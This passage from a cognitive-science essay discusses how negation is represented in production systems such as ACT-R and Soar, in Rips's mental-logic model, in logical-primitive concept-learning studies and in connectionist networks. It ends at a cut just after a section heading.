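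The rule that supplies the negation also has a negated condition, "no key is in view". That condition is safe because the system has already searched the drawer properly, so not seeing a key is evidence that there isn't one. The explicit negation preserves this result after the drawer is shut.

ACT-R and Soar similarly distinguish a failed search of long-term memory from no search at all. When an attempt to recall something fails, a "failure" signal appears in working memory, and rules can respond to it. But someone who tries and fails to remember putting the key in the drawer has not learned that the key is somewhere else.

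### When absence counts as denial

A rule that treats a missing record as a denial relies on the closed-world assumption: every fact of a certain kind is on record, so any claim of that kind that is not on record is false. This assumption allows a hotel clerk to conclude that a room is free because the register lists no guest for it, without needing an entry for everyone who is not staying there.

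The assumption is safe in Soar's world of blocks. The program counts a block as clear if there is no record of another block on top of it. It starts with a full description of the scene, makes every move itself and updates the record each time, so it cannot miss a block. The assumption is riskier for the robot, since an obstacle may be outside the range of its sensors. The robot can still assume that the path is clear if it keeps checking and can stop in time.

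The assumption holds only if the record is complete and up to date and the system can find what is in it. The last requirement is a problem for ACT-R. Its working memory holds only a few items, so the absence of a fact from working memory is almost no evidence that the fact is false. Most of an ACT-R model's knowledge is in long-term memory, and Laird notes that the model never retrieves items with very low activation.

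People seem to assume that their knowledge is complete about some subjects and not others. A woman asked whether her brother has ever been to prison may say no, because she would have heard about it. If asked the same about her dentist, she will probably say that she doesn't know. She may have no record of a prison sentence in either case, but she has more reason to think that her knowledge of her brother is complete. A production system could do the same, but its rules would need to test whether it has reason to think its knowledge is complete, as well as whether the record is missing.

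### Structure in the data

In the key example, a piece of structured data and a process that used it produced the right inference. The production cycle did not make the difference, because the version that gave the right answer and the one that gave the wrong answer both matched, selected and fired rules in the same way. An ordinary program would have succeeded or failed just as they did.

A production system does not determine what form its data takes. Soar stores each item as an object, an attribute and a value, so it could record that the key is not in the drawer by giving the key the attribute "in drawer" with the value "no". This is an explicit negation, but no part of it is the thought that the key is in the drawer. Alternatively, Soar could store that thought as an object and link it to another object that means "not". A general rule for disjunctive syllogism could then use the same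 thought wherever it appeared. The linked form also allows "not" to apply to a combination of thoughts. The argument from negation supports this kind of representation, but the programmer has to choose it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn write that classical architecture is "not, per se, committed" to explicit rules. A classical machine could have disjunctive syllogism built into its mechanism without storing a rule for it. Fodor and Pylyshyn treat which mental processes follow explicit rules as an empirical question, and point out that classicists have disagreed about it. Their definition also allows symbolic operations to happen one at a time or all at once.

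Psychologists who explain deduction with rules disagree about which rules are basic. Lance Rips thinks rules of inference are, while Marc Eisenstadt and Simon think production rules are more basic. To settle this dispute, defenders of production systems need evidence that does not depend on negation.

### Other grounds for production rules

One argument for this view is that production rules are easy to add. Each rule states when it applies and what it does, so a learner can acquire one without rewriting the others. Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011), in *The human Turing machine*, list this among the advantages of production systems, since it would allow people to build complex mental procedures piece by piece. In an ordinary program, adding a step often means changing other parts of the program so that they call it at the right moment. However, a new rule can compete with old ones,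 and the system has to learn when to prefer it.

ACT-R's account of learning also supports production rules, and more strongly than the fan effect does, because its predictions depend on how the rules combine. Merging rules explains why practice makes people faster, and it uses the same cycle that solves the problem in the first place. ACT-R predicts that retrievals from long-term memory should drop out with practice, because a merged rule no longer has to wait for them. The more general claim that people manipulate structured symbols would not predict which steps should drop out.

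Experiments on doing two things at once suggest that people have the kind of bottleneck these theories describe. Suppose someone has to press a key when they hear a tone and name a letter when they see it. If the letter appears while they are still dealing with the tone, they are slower to name it. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. It occurs even when the two tasks use different senses and different parts of the body, so it is hard to attribute to busy eyes or hands. In ACT-R, the delay occurs because both tasks need rules and only one rule can fire at a time.

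The bottleneck is not perfectly strict. Zylberberg and colleagues describe evidence that people asked to add 2 to a number and compare the result with 5 seem to start comparing before they finish adding. They suggest that one operation dominates while others make some progress in the background. That fits a competition between partly active rules better than a sequence of fully separate steps. But any system that carried out one symbolic operation at a time would have a bottleneck, even if it had no production rules.

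The 50-millisecond figure is weak evidence by itself. As Fodor and Pylyshyn argue, the absolute speed of a process depends on the machinery that carries it out, while the relative times that different problems take help show which steps the mind goes through. The refractory period is a relative delay of this kind, but it is better evidence for a limit on selection than for if-then rules. Researchers have also built neural versions of production systems, which bear on whether a brain could run one.

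### Is only deliberate thought a production system?

A more modest proposal is that production rules control only slow, deliberate thought, and that faster processes produce most of our thinking. Most adults know at once that 2 + 2 is 4, but have to work out 17 × 24. One way is to multiply 10 by 24 and 7 by 24, keep the results in mind, and add 240 to 168. Some of these steps may happen automatically, but a person still has to put them in order and remember which ones are left.

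Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that conscious reasoning works this way. In their theory, many brain processes run in parallel and supply information to a slow production system. Possible rules compete until one gathers enough support, and the winner changes the contents of memory, which starts the next competition. They present the theory as a conceptual framework, but also cite a simulation in which a network of model neurons carried out two tasks and closely matched human response times in several experiments, including ones on the refractory period. The simulation tested a short sequence of simple decisions, so it leaves open whether the same process could support a chain of reasoning.

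The writer Kaj Sotala (2019) took up this theory in *Subagents, neural Turing machines, thought selection, and blindspots*. In a follow-up essay, *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, Sotala applied it to the distinction, popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, between fast, intuitive "System 1" thinking and slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking. Sotala argues that deliberate thought consists largely of automatic steps that rules link through working memory. To count the letter "a" on a page, for instance, a person recognises each "a" automatically and then follows a rule to add one to the total.

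Sotala's sources support parts of this picture. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, psychologists who helped to develop the distinction, define deliberate thought by its use of working memory to reason about hypothetical situations. They do not say that it is made of automatic steps, which Sotala presents as an inference from their definition. Evans also doubts that deliberate reasoning is a single system, and compares it to committees that the mind assembles for particular problems. Sotala redescribes ten of Kahneman's examples in terms of rules and automatic steps, partly by introspection. This shows that the account can cover a range of tasks, but another theory could describe them differently.

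The Common Model of Cognition is an attempt by researchers to set out what they agree on about human-like minds. According to *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025), it contains sixteen assumptions about how the parts of the mind work. Processing is parallel within and between those parts, but behaviour is sequential, with a decision about every 50 milliseconds. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) describes reasoning as a series of these steps, in which procedural memory reads working memory and selects one action at a time. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) still treats ACT-R and Soar as the model's representative examples.

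In *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition*, Conway-Smith and West argue that intuitive thought, like deliberate thought, needs production rules and working memory. A practised rule fires automatically when its condition appears, which is how people describe System 1. Deliberate thought takes longer because it involves more rules and more retrievals from long-term memory. Their view conflicts with the usual claim that intuitive thought does not use working memory, but part of the disagreement is about what the term means. They count any buffer that a rule reads as working memory, whereas psychologists often mean a limited store that people use with effort.

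The Common Model also depends less on production rules than its examples suggest. It does not specify the mechanisms that carry out its functions, and Laird reports no consensus on whether the basic unit of procedural memory is a single rule, as in ACT-R, or a collection of rules, as in Soar. Researchers agree more on the sequence of decisions than on the mechanism that makes them. Dehaene's later work also leaves the mechanism open. *Symbols and mental programs*, by Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues, proposes that people have several languages of thought, for subjects such as mathematics and music, whose symbols they combine into mental programs. Those programs could have a rich structure whether or not production rules ran them.

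The two views can explain the lost-key inference differently if "it is in the coat" comes to mind automatically as soon as people find the drawer empty. The modest proposal could assign this step to a fast process that uses no production rules. The Common Model would still assign it to the cycle, perhaps as a single well-practised rule.

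## Rule-based models of deduction and of learning logical concepts

Psychologists have built "not" into two kinds of symbolic model. In theories of mental logic, people prove conclusions using rules, including some that add or remove a "not". In models of concept learning, people define new categories by combining a few logical operations, usually including "not". In both, changing how the model handles negation changes which mistakes it predicts.

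### Proofs in the head

In *The psychology of proof* (1994), the psychologist Lance Rips presented a detailed theory of mental logic as a computer model called PSYCOP. According to the theory, people judge an argument by trying to build a mental proof, a series of steps in memory that links the premises to the conclusion.

PSYCOP builds its proofs by natural deduction, a method that the logicians Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski devised in the 1930s. The formal rules for this part of logic centre on counterparts of "not", "if", "or" and "and" (Johnson-Laird, 2010, *Deductive reasoning*). Some rules let you draw conclusions from a statement that contains one of these words, and others let you derive such a statement. According to *Negation Rules*, part of a Kansas State University textbook, you derive a "not" statement by assuming a claim, deriving a contradiction from it, and concluding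 that the claim is false.

Suppose that the key always makes the drawer rattle when someone shakes it. Someone shakes the drawer and hears nothing. The proof that the key is not in the drawer goes as follows:

1. If the key is in the drawer, the drawer rattles. (Premise)
2. The drawer does not rattle. (Premise)
3. Suppose that the key is in the drawer.
4. Then the drawer rattles. (From 1 and 3)
5. But lines 2 and 4 contradict each other.
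6. So the key is not in the drawer.

PSYCOP needs a goal to find line 3, because nothing in the premises suggests that supposition. It starts from the conclusion to be proved, "the key is not in the drawer", and looks for a rule that produces statements of that form. The negation rule does, so PSYCOP adopts the subgoal of deriving a contradiction from "the key is in the drawer". Some other rules can run without a goal. Splitting "A and B" into A and B is safe because the process soon ends. But if the rule for joining statements with "and" ran without a goal, a system could go from A to "A and A" and then to ever longer statements.

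Line 3 must also be kept distinct from facts. If a production system added "the key is in the drawer" to working memory without marking it as a supposition, other rules would use it as a fact, and the system might open the drawer. PSYCOP keeps a supposition and its consequences in a separate part of the proof, so that line 4 is not kept after the supposition it depends on is dropped. A production system can do the same by labelling items in memory, but its designer has to provide the labels and the rules that respect them.

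### Which arguments people accept

The argument about the rattling drawer has the form "if A then B; not B; so not A", which logicians call modus tollens. Course notes from Queen's University (2013) explain that this rule can be derived from more basic ones. People accept it much less often than modus ponens, which has the form "if A then B; A; so B". Defenders of mental logic think this is because modus tollens takes more work. In their view, people have a direct rule for modus ponens but none for modus tollens, so they have to think of a supposition, follow it to a contradiction and then reject it.

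The word "not" does not cause the difficulty by itself. Disjunctive syllogism also has a negative premise, and PSYCOP has a direct rule for it. Johnson-Laird gives an example in *Against Logical Form* (2010): either the government subsidised the bank or the bank went broke, and the bank didn't go broke. Nearly everyone infers that the government subsidised it, though Johnson-Laird explains this with mental models of the possible situations rather than with rules.

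To predict how many people will accept an argument, Rips assumes that each rule may sometimes be unavailable, and estimates how often from people's answers. In *A Logical Design for the Mind?*, their 1996 review of the book, Cosmides and Tooby report that these estimates vary widely. The rule for inferring "A and B" from A and B appears to be always available, as does the rule for inferring C from A and "if A or B, then C". But the rule for inferring "A or B" from A is unavailable more than 80% of the time.

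These gaps matter more in longer proofs. Suppose every rule were available 80% of the time, independently of the others, and there were only one way to reach each conclusion. People would then find a one-step proof 80% of the time, a three-step proof 51% of the time and a ten-step proof 11% of the time.

Cosmides and Tooby accept that the theory broadly explains which problems people find hard, because the hard ones require rules that are less often available. But they doubt that evolution would produce a mind whose rules were available only at random. Understanding the grammar of a sentence seems to take at least as many inferences as solving these problems, yet people do it with very few errors. Another weakness is that Rips estimated the availabilities from people's judgements of arguments, so a good fit to such judgements is less impressive.

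People may sometimes reject the step from A to "A or B" because the conclusion is a strange thing to say, even if they have the rule and can see that it follows. For example, someone who knows that the key is in the drawer would mislead a friend by saying that it is in the drawer or the coat.

The effect of subject matter is harder for the theory to explain. PSYCOP's rules depend only on the form of an argument, but people often reason well about one topic and badly about another when the form is the same. Rips can explain this by assuming that people add background knowledge to the premises, but the theory does not predict what they will add, and he acknowledges that such explanations come after the fact. Cosmides and Tooby propose that people have some logical rules alongside specialised procedures for topics such as social exchange. They are not neutral judges, because they developed a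 theory of that kind, but they also think Rips's model compares well with the theory of mental models.

Rips (2008), in *Logical Approaches to Human Deductive Reasoning*, also replies to psychologists who think that people are simply illogical. He points out that experimenters usually mark an answer wrong because it breaks the rules of one particular system of logic. If that system is too narrow, the answer might still be logical. This is a fair point, but it carries a risk for the theory, since a psychologist who could always choose another logic would never have to admit that people had made a mistake.

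### Does logic rest on production rules, or the reverse?

Rips thinks deduction could be the mind's general-purpose programming language, which it also uses to carry out other kinds of thinking. On this view, production systems rest on logic. Cosmides and Tooby accept the comparison and describe Soar and ACT\*, a forerunner of ACT-R, as special cases of Rips's system that use only two of its many rules.

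One production rule in the brick-sorting program applies to any brick in the hand. To use it on brick B, the system has to go from a rule about every brick to one about B, which logicians call universal instantiation. It then checks that B is in the hand and draws the consequence, which looks like modus ponens. But the premises of a logical inference are still true after the conclusion has been drawn, whereas firing this rule makes its own condition false, because B is no longer in the hand once the system has put it down.

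Having only two built-in rules also matters less than it may seem, because a programmer could write PSYCOP's other rules, including the one for negation, as production rules.

In 1997, Marc Eisenstadt and Herbert Simon argued for the opposite order, in which evolution gave people a production system, along with mechanisms for recognising patterns and searching for solutions, and people built formal logic on top of it. They also suggested that the conclusion of a simple valid argument feels as though it must be true because it comes to mind automatically, through a production rule that fires when someone grasps the premises.

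That explanation seems incomplete, because many automatic thoughts feel nothing like deductions. "Salt" makes people think of pepper, but nobody feels that pepper follows from salt. Eisenstadt and Simon could reply that this is an association, not the firing of a production rule. They would then need to explain why the firing of a rule feels different, since both are automatic.

Each kind of system can imitate the other, so whether people can draw a given inference will not settle which is more basic. A training experiment might settle it. People could practise an invalid pattern, such as "if A then B; B; so A", until they answered as quickly as they do for modus ponens. If deductions feel compelling because rules fire automatically, the invalid pattern should come to feel compelling too. If people have built-in logical rules, they might learn to answer quickly without feeling that the answer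 had to be true.

Evidence from development or brain injury could also help. A person who stopped at red lights and followed other familiar "if-then" rules, but could not infer B from the stated premises "if A then B" and "A", would suggest that production rules can work without logic. If nobody had one ability without the other, that would favour Rips, though a production system with an innate rule for modus ponens would explain it just as well.

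If people learn the negation rule, proof by contradiction should be much more common among those who have studied mathematics or law, whereas if everyone is born with the rule, schooling should mainly affect how reliably they think of using it. These predictions overlap, because a rule that a person rarely thinks of using looks much like one they have not learned. A better test would be whether people with no training occasionally produce such proofs unprompted.

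### Learning a category from examples

In most experiments on deduction, the premises contain the word "not", so participants might be relying on what they know about English. Experiments on concept learning avoid this by showing people objects and asking which ones belong to a category. If negation affects which categories are easy to learn, it plays a part in people's thinking even when nobody has said "not".

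Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published the classic study in 1961. Their objects varied in three features with two values each, for example black or white, square or triangle, and large or small. This gave eight objects, four of which belonged to each category. The 70 ways to choose four of the eight reduce to six types if we ignore which feature plays which part.

The table gives an example of each type. The third column shows how many features appear in the shortest rule written with "and", "or" and "not", counting repeats. The last column shows how many pairs of members differ in only one feature, a rough measure of how much the members resemble each other.

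| Type | Example | Mentions of features | Similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Black objects | 1 | 4 |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 4 | 2 |
| III | Large black objects and small squares | 4 | 3 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the features black, square and large | 5 | 3 |
| V | All the black objects except the small triangle, plus the small white triangle | 6 | 2 |
| VI | Objects with exactly one or all three of the features black, square and large | 10 | 0 |

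People found Type I easiest, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally Type VI. If people relied on resemblance alone, Type II should have been harder than Types III and IV, because fewer of its members are alike. The length of the rule predicts difficulty better, but it wrongly predicts that Types II and III will be equally hard.

An extra operation might fix this. The Type II category contains objects with exactly one of the features "black" and "triangle". If the mind had a single symbol for "exactly one of", this rule would mention only two features. But by using the symbol twice, people could then express Type VI with only three mentions, which is fewer than Type III or IV needs. Since Type VI was the hardest of all, people probably don't have such a symbol, or find it costly to use. (Gary Lupyan has used results on category learning to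 argue against built-in logical operators altogether.)

### Comparing sets of logical primitives

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, applied this kind of reasoning on a larger scale. A primitive is an operation a mind does not have to build out of others. Two sets of primitives may express the same categories but differ in which ones they express briefly. If people prefer short rules, the order in which they learn categories is evidence about their primitives.

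The experiment tested 1,596 people online on 108 concepts, such as "circle", "circle or blue" and "the same shape as a blue object". Participants had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", supposedly a word in an alien language. They saw a set of one to five objects, which varied in shape, colour and size, and said which ones were wudsy. They then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen while they tried the next set. Each concept had 25 sets. Participants gave the right answer for 78% of objects, compared with 56% for guessing.

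The researchers compared these responses with those of a model learner. The model combines primitives into possible rules and assigns each rule a probability:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

The first term on the right favours short rules, and the second favours rules that agree with the examples so far. When the concept to be learned is "circle and not blue", for instance, the model at first favours the simpler rule "circle" and switches to the correct rule as examples accumulate. It also gives recent examples more weight, to allow for forgetting.

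Piantadosi and colleagues used two sequences of examples for each concept. They set the model's parameters using people's responses to one sequence, then tested its predictions on the other. The results below are for concepts that need only simple logical operations. NAND means "not both" and NOR means "neither", and either alone is enough to define all the other operations. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to people's responses, so scores nearer zero are better.

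| What the model could use | Score | Variation in responses explained |
|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | −16,297 | 88% |
| "And", "or", "not", "if and only if" | −16,305 | 88% |
| "And", "or", "not" | −16,427 | 87% |
| NAND only | −16,816 | 84% |
| NOR only | −16,860 | 85% |
| Similarity to earlier sets | −23,634 | 55% |
| Single features, with no operations | −31,671 | 54% |

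The models that combined features into rules did far better than the one that relied on similarity. Among the rule-based models, those with a varied set of operations did best. Piantadosi and colleagues could not reliably separate the top few, and they found no significant difference between the best set and plain "and", "or" and "not". The best set did significantly better than NAND alone or NOR alone. A mind with the fewest possible primitives would therefore match human learning poorly, even though it could express the same concepts.

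### What the experiment reveals about "not"

Both of the best-scoring sets contain "not" as a separate operation, but none of the comparisons removes only "not". The model with single features also lacks "and" and "or", so its failure could be due to lacking any of the three.

NAND comes closer to a test because it has no separate symbol for "not", so "not blue" has to be written as "not both blue and blue". It scores 389 points worse than "and", "or" and "not" together. But NAND also makes "and" awkward, since "circle and blue" becomes "not both X and X", where X stands for "not both circle and blue". Some of the 389 points may therefore be unrelated to negation. A cleaner test would keep "and" and "or" but allow "not blue" to be defined only indirectly, for example as "if it is blue, then something false is true".

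Sets of signed features cannot express the concept "not both circle and blue", yet it was among the third of concepts on which people were most accurate. This is limited evidence that they learned the concept. With three shapes and three colours, only one combination in nine is a blue circle, so a participant who called everything wudsy would be right about eight times in nine. The researchers needed a model because high accuracy may mean either that people have learned a rule or that a simpler rule gives nearly the same answers.

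Some participants had to learn a concept that applied only to a single tallest object, while others had to learn one that also allowed ties. Both groups described their concept as "tallest". Piantadosi and colleagues take this as some evidence that people did not store the concepts as English phrases, since the English word does not distinguish between the two. But people often write less than they are thinking, so a participant might have had a fuller English phrase in mind.

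Even if a cleaner test favoured "not", it would not show that the mind stores a symbol for it. The primitives affect the model's predictions by making some concepts simpler than others. Any system that found the same concepts easy and made the same mistakes would fit the data equally well, with or without a symbol for "not". A network might do so because of how it was trained. Piantadosi and colleagues invite connectionists and the builders of cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar to produce a model that fits the data better.

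We can learn little about production rules from the model, because it describes which rules a learner should favour after seeing certain examples, not how the mind arrives at them. It also predicts a group's responses, not any one person's. Individuals often seemed to grasp a concept suddenly and make few mistakes afterwards, but they did so at different points, so average accuracy rose gradually. A production system that tests one possible rule at a time might produce that pattern, but so might an ordinary program.

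### Could people learn "not" itself?

The participants were adults, so the experiment cannot show whether they were born with their primitives. Piantadosi and colleagues note that an operation may behave like a primitive in adults because they learned it as children and have used it ever since. Piantadosi has since argued that learners could construct almost any logical operation from simpler, nonlogical parts.

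The argument uses combinatory logic, a mathematical system in which a few basic operations copy, discard and rearrange symbols. Suppose that a learner has one operation that takes two items and returns the first, and another that returns the second. Call them FIRST and SECOND, and let FIRST stand for "true" and SECOND for "false". The learner can then define "not" as follows:

not p = apply p to the pair (SECOND, FIRST)

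"Not p" applies p to the pair (SECOND, FIRST), where FIRST means "true" and selects the first item in a pair, and SECOND means "false" and selects the second. If p is true, it selects SECOND, so the result is false. If p is false, it selects FIRST, so the result is true. The definition therefore reverses the truth value of p using only operations that select items from a pair. It also works when p is itself a negation, so "not not p" gives back the original value.

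This shows that a learner could acquire "not" without being born with it, but not that children acquire it this way. Children would need a reason to try this definition rather than the many others they could build, such as noticing that it fits how adults use the word "no". They would also need to be able to combine symbols and apply operations to them from the start. Piantadosi suggests that very simple physical processes could provide that ability. If so, people would need to inherit only a way of manipulating symbols, and could build logic from that.

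## The connectionist view that negation needs no symbol

Many connectionists think that a mind can handle "not" without a symbol for it. Some have designed networks that distinguish a denied fact from an unknown one, and others have trained networks on negative sentences without building in anything special for the word "not". A broader claim is that the symbols people manipulate are mainly spoken or written, and that symbolic reasoning in the head is a learned, imperfect imitation of manipulating them.

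### A unit that computes "not"

A single unit can compute negation if it has one input with a weight of −1 and turns on whenever its weighted input exceeds −0.5. When the input is 1, the weighted input is −1 and the unit stays off, but when the input is 0, the weighted input is 0 and the unit turns on. A unit with two inputs, each with a weight of −1, and a threshold of −1.5 turns on unless both inputs are on. If one input detects red things and the other detects round things, this unit turns on for exactly the things that are not both red and round.

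Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues (1986) used similar units in a network that plays tic-tac-toe, described in *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Some of the network's units detect empty lines. These detectors have negative thresholds, so they are on by default, and any piece on a line inhibits that line's detectors and turns them off. When on, they weakly favour moves on their line. At the start of a game no other detectors are active, and the network usually takes the centre square because it lies on the most lines.

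Responding to an empty line in this way falls short of thinking that the line is empty. The detectors work because the network has input units for every piece in every square. If someone covered half the board, the detectors for the covered lines would turn on too. The detectors therefore have the same weakness as a negated condition in a production system, which succeeds whether a fact is false or merely missing.

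A person can also consider a negative thought without believing it, as in "if the key is not in the drawer, I left it at work". The single unit has no equivalent of this, because it turns on only when its input is off. It also works for only one input, so a network that computes "not" for the drawer needs another unit for the coat.

### Yes, no and don't know

*A Connectionist Treatment of Negation and Inconsistency* (Shastri and Grannes, 1996) presents a network that can tell a denied fact from an unknown one. In its example, people hear that John has been to Canada but not to Europe. They can answer at once that he has been to North America, that he has not been to France, and that they don't know whether he has been to Australia. A system that treated every missing fact as false would wrongly answer "no" about Australia.

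The network has a cluster of nodes for each predicate, such as "loves" or "is married to". The cluster for "loves" contains:

- two role nodes, one for the person who loves and one for the person loved;
- an enabler, which is active while the network is checking a claim about who loves whom;
- a positive collector, which becomes active if memory supports the claim;
- a negative collector, which becomes active if memory supports the claim's negation.

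The two collectors inhibit each other. Strong activity in the positive collector alone means "yes", strong activity in the negative collector alone means "no", and little activity in either means "don't know".

The network uses timing to record who loves whom. Its nodes fire rhythmically, and a person's node fires in step with the node for that person's role. When the network represents Mary loving Tom, the "Mary" node fires in step with the "lover" node, and the "Tom" node fires in step with the "loved" node. When it represents Tom loving Mary, the roles switch. An unordered set of features would not distinguish the two cases.

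Suppose the network's long-term memory contains the fact that Tom does not love Susan. The question "Does Tom love Susan?" turns on the enabler, while "Tom" fires in step with "lover" and "Susan" with "loved". This pattern matches the stored fact, so the fact's own node turns on and activates the negative collector, and the answer is "no". If the question is whether John loves Susan and no stored fact matches, neither collector turns on.

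### Rules and contrapositives

Rules are links between clusters. To store the rule that a bachelor is not married to anyone, the designer links the enabler for "married" to the enabler for "bachelor", and the positive collector for "bachelor" to the negative collector for "married". Asking whether John is married to Susan then prompts a check on whether John is a bachelor. If he is stored in memory as a bachelor, activation passes to the negative collector for "married", and the answer is "no".

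We can treat John's travels in the same way by writing the geography as rules. "Anyone who has been to Canada has been to North America" gives the first answer. The answer about France requires the rule "anyone who has not been to Europe has not been to France". This is the contrapositive of "anyone who has been to France has been to Europe", formed by swapping its two parts and negating both. The two rules are logically equivalent, but Shastri and Grannes store them separately, so memory may contain one without the other. With only the rule about people who have been to France, the network would answer "don't know" about France, even though it has stored that John has not been to Europe.

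People have a similar difficulty with modus tollens, the step from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". Rips's theory of mental logic explains this by the number of steps in the proof, which is the same for every topic. Shastri and Grannes's design suggests that the difficulty should vary with the topic, because a person may have learned the contrapositive of one rule but not another. That fits the general finding that subject matter affects reasoning, though Shastri and Grannes did not compare their network's answers with people's.

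### Noticing a contradiction

Because the collectors are separate, memory can contain inconsistent beliefs without causing an immediate problem. If a question draws on both beliefs, both collectors may become strongly active despite inhibiting each other. An additional node with a threshold of 1.5 receives activation from both and signals a contradiction. For example, if memory records that John is a bachelor, the news that he is married to Susan activates the positive collector for "married" directly and the negative one through the rule about bachelors. Shastri and Grannes leave open whether the network should then reject the news or revise its belief about John.

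Shastri and Grannes also simulated a mistake. Mary is on her way to the post office when John asks whether it is Presidents' Day. She realises that the post office is closed and turns back, so she must have known enough to work this out earlier. In the simulation, her memory contains a default rule that post offices open on weekdays, with a weight of 0.7, and a firm rule that they close on federal holidays, with a weight of 1.

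When simulated Mary checks whether the post office is open, the default rule takes effect first. The positive collector passes the threshold for accepting an answer after 12 cycles and stays above it for about 20. She needs only 10 cycles above the threshold to accept "yes" and set off. Working out that it is the third Monday in February, and therefore Presidents' Day, a federal holiday, would have taken longer. John's question starts that inference directly, and the inference's conclusion suppresses the earlier "yes".

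This is a plausible account of how people overlook things they know. It doesn't favour connectionism over production systems, though, because a production system could make the same mistake if it retrieved the default rule first and acted on it.

### Can the network put one negation inside another?

Shastri and Grannes's negative collectors partly answer the objection that a network might be able to negate a thought about the key but not one about the umbrella. Every predicate has a negative collector, so the network can store a negation of any simple claim it can represent. But the designers built those collectors in. In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that building a network that happens to be systematic is not enough, because connectionists have to explain why minds must be systematic (recounted in Bechtel and Abrahamsen, *Connectionism and the Mind*, 2002). Bechtel and Abrahamsen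 accept that systematicity needs an explanation, but they think this standard is too high. Even classical systems can fail to meet it, since a system may have symbols with parts but lack the processes to recombine them.

Shastri and Grannes do not discuss negations inside negations, and their design has no obvious place for them. A negative collector belongs to one predicate and cannot attach to another negative collector. The network could treat "it is not the case that the key is not in the drawer" as "the key is in the drawer" and activate the positive collector. This would give the right answer, but the network would not distinguish the two thoughts.

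"Not both red and round" is harder to represent. Someone who knows only this about a ball doesn't know whether it is red or whether it is round, so all four of the network's collectors for "red" and "round" would be inactive, just as if the person knew nothing about the ball. A pair of rules could store the information: if the ball is red it is not round, and if it is round it is not red. But these rules are links in long-term memory, whereas a person can understand "not both red and round" on first hearing it and forget it a minute later. A separate cluster for "both red and round", with its own negative collector, would also work, but the network would need a new cluster for every combination.

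The same method works for the lost key. "The key is in the drawer or the coat" becomes two rules: if the key is not in the drawer, it is in the coat, and if it is not in the coat, it is in the drawer. Until someone searches, the answer to "is it in the coat?" is "don't know". Once memory contains the negative fact about the drawer, the answer is "yes". The network therefore doesn't output "coat" too early, unlike the rule with a negated condition. But each "or" has to become a pair of links before the network can use it.

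This network is also only a partial alternative to symbols. Bechtel and Abrahamsen discuss an earlier version among the networks that explicitly implement rules and representations. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes implementing some language of thought from implementing a particular one, such as a certain production system. The roles and fillers in Shastri and Grannes's network recombine much as symbols do, so the network may implement a limited language of thought. But it does not work like ACT-R, because activation spreads along many rules at once and nothing selects a single rule to fire.

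### Treating "not" like any other word

A more radical approach is to let a network learn "not" the same way it learns "coin" or "blue". Huette, Anderson and colleagues (2011) did this in *A one-stage distributed processing account of linguistic negation*, using a simple recurrent network that read each sentence one word at a time. Huette and Anderson (2012) developed the idea in *Negation without symbols*, arguing that such a network can encode negation in one step, without an explicit logical operation.

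Half of the training sentences were affirmative and half were negated. Some had two possible endings, such as "The coin is heads-up" and "The coin is tails-up". Others had four, such as a child being angry, annoyed, calm or content. At each word, the network had to predict the next word and activate the perceptual features that go with the current word. There were 63 features: 33 visual, 11 for bodily position and movement, 5 for sound, 8 for emotion and 6 for smell and taste. The first author decided which features went with which words.

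The training signal for "The coin is not heads-up" contained the features of a coin that is tails-up. The network received no such signal for "the", "is" or "not", so it had to learn the effect of "not" from what followed. Huette and colleagues compare this to hearing a sentence while looking at the thing it describes.

They then treated the activation of each feature as a coordinate, so that a sentence traced a path from one point to another. After "The shoe is not", the network was at a point about halfway between the points for a tied shoe and an untied one. It then moved close to the point for a tied shoe if the next word was "untied", and close to the point for an untied shoe if the next word was "tied". The match was not exact, because "The shoe is tied" activated a feature for happiness and "The shoe is not untied" did not, although nothing in the training signal distinguished the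 two sentences. For a computer that could be blue, green, grey or white, "not" mostly removed the features of the rejected colour and weakly activated features of the others.

To test generalisation, Huette and colleagues gave the network sentences about a clean egg and a dirty egg. It had been trained on all the words, but not in those combinations. It activated suitable features for "The egg is clean" and "The egg is dirty", and less suitable ones for the negated versions. Still, "not dirty" ended nearer to "clean" than to "dirty", and "not clean" ended near "dirty".

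This is modest generalisation from a very small set of sentences. It does not support Huette and colleagues' suggestion that, after a little experience, almost anything can be negated as easily as a familiar sentence. The egg test used only words on which the network had already had some training, so it does not address Marcus's argument about networks of this type, which concerns new items with features that were never active in training.

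The network's task was also easier than negation in general. With two possible endings, it could learn to replace each state with its opposite. "Not heads-up" then amounts to "tails-up", which is more than the sentence implies, because the coin might be standing on its edge. The mixture of colours for "not blue" partly avoids this problem, but it includes only colours that the network has seen on computers. The training sentences described in the paper also always put "not" after "is", so the network did not have to distinguish "not red but round" from "red but not round".

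### Do people reverse a picture in their heads?

Huette and colleagues also looked for evidence that people understand negation in one step. Twenty-four students heard sentences such as "The towel is not on the bar", then saw two pictures and moved the mouse cursor to the one that matched. If they had first settled on the picture of the towel on the bar and then rejected it, the cursor should have headed towards that picture before turning away.

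Students took longer on negated sentences than on affirmative ones (3.18 seconds compared with 2.61) and were right less often (93% of the time compared with 97%). But the cursor strayed no further towards the wrong picture after a negated sentence. It sped up more slowly at first and then moved faster. Huette and colleagues take this as a sign that several possible meanings competed until one won.

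The evidence for a single step is weak. The pictures appeared only after the sentence had ended, so a student could have imagined the towel on the bar and rejected that image before having anywhere to move the cursor. Huette and colleagues concede that the logical account can also explain their results and that a failure to find a difference proves little. A later study, *Putting context into context* (Huette, 2016), found that the cursor strayed further towards the wrong picture for affirmative sentences than for negated ones. That counts against a simple reversal, but it does not settle whether people use a symbol for "not".

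### Logic as pattern recognition

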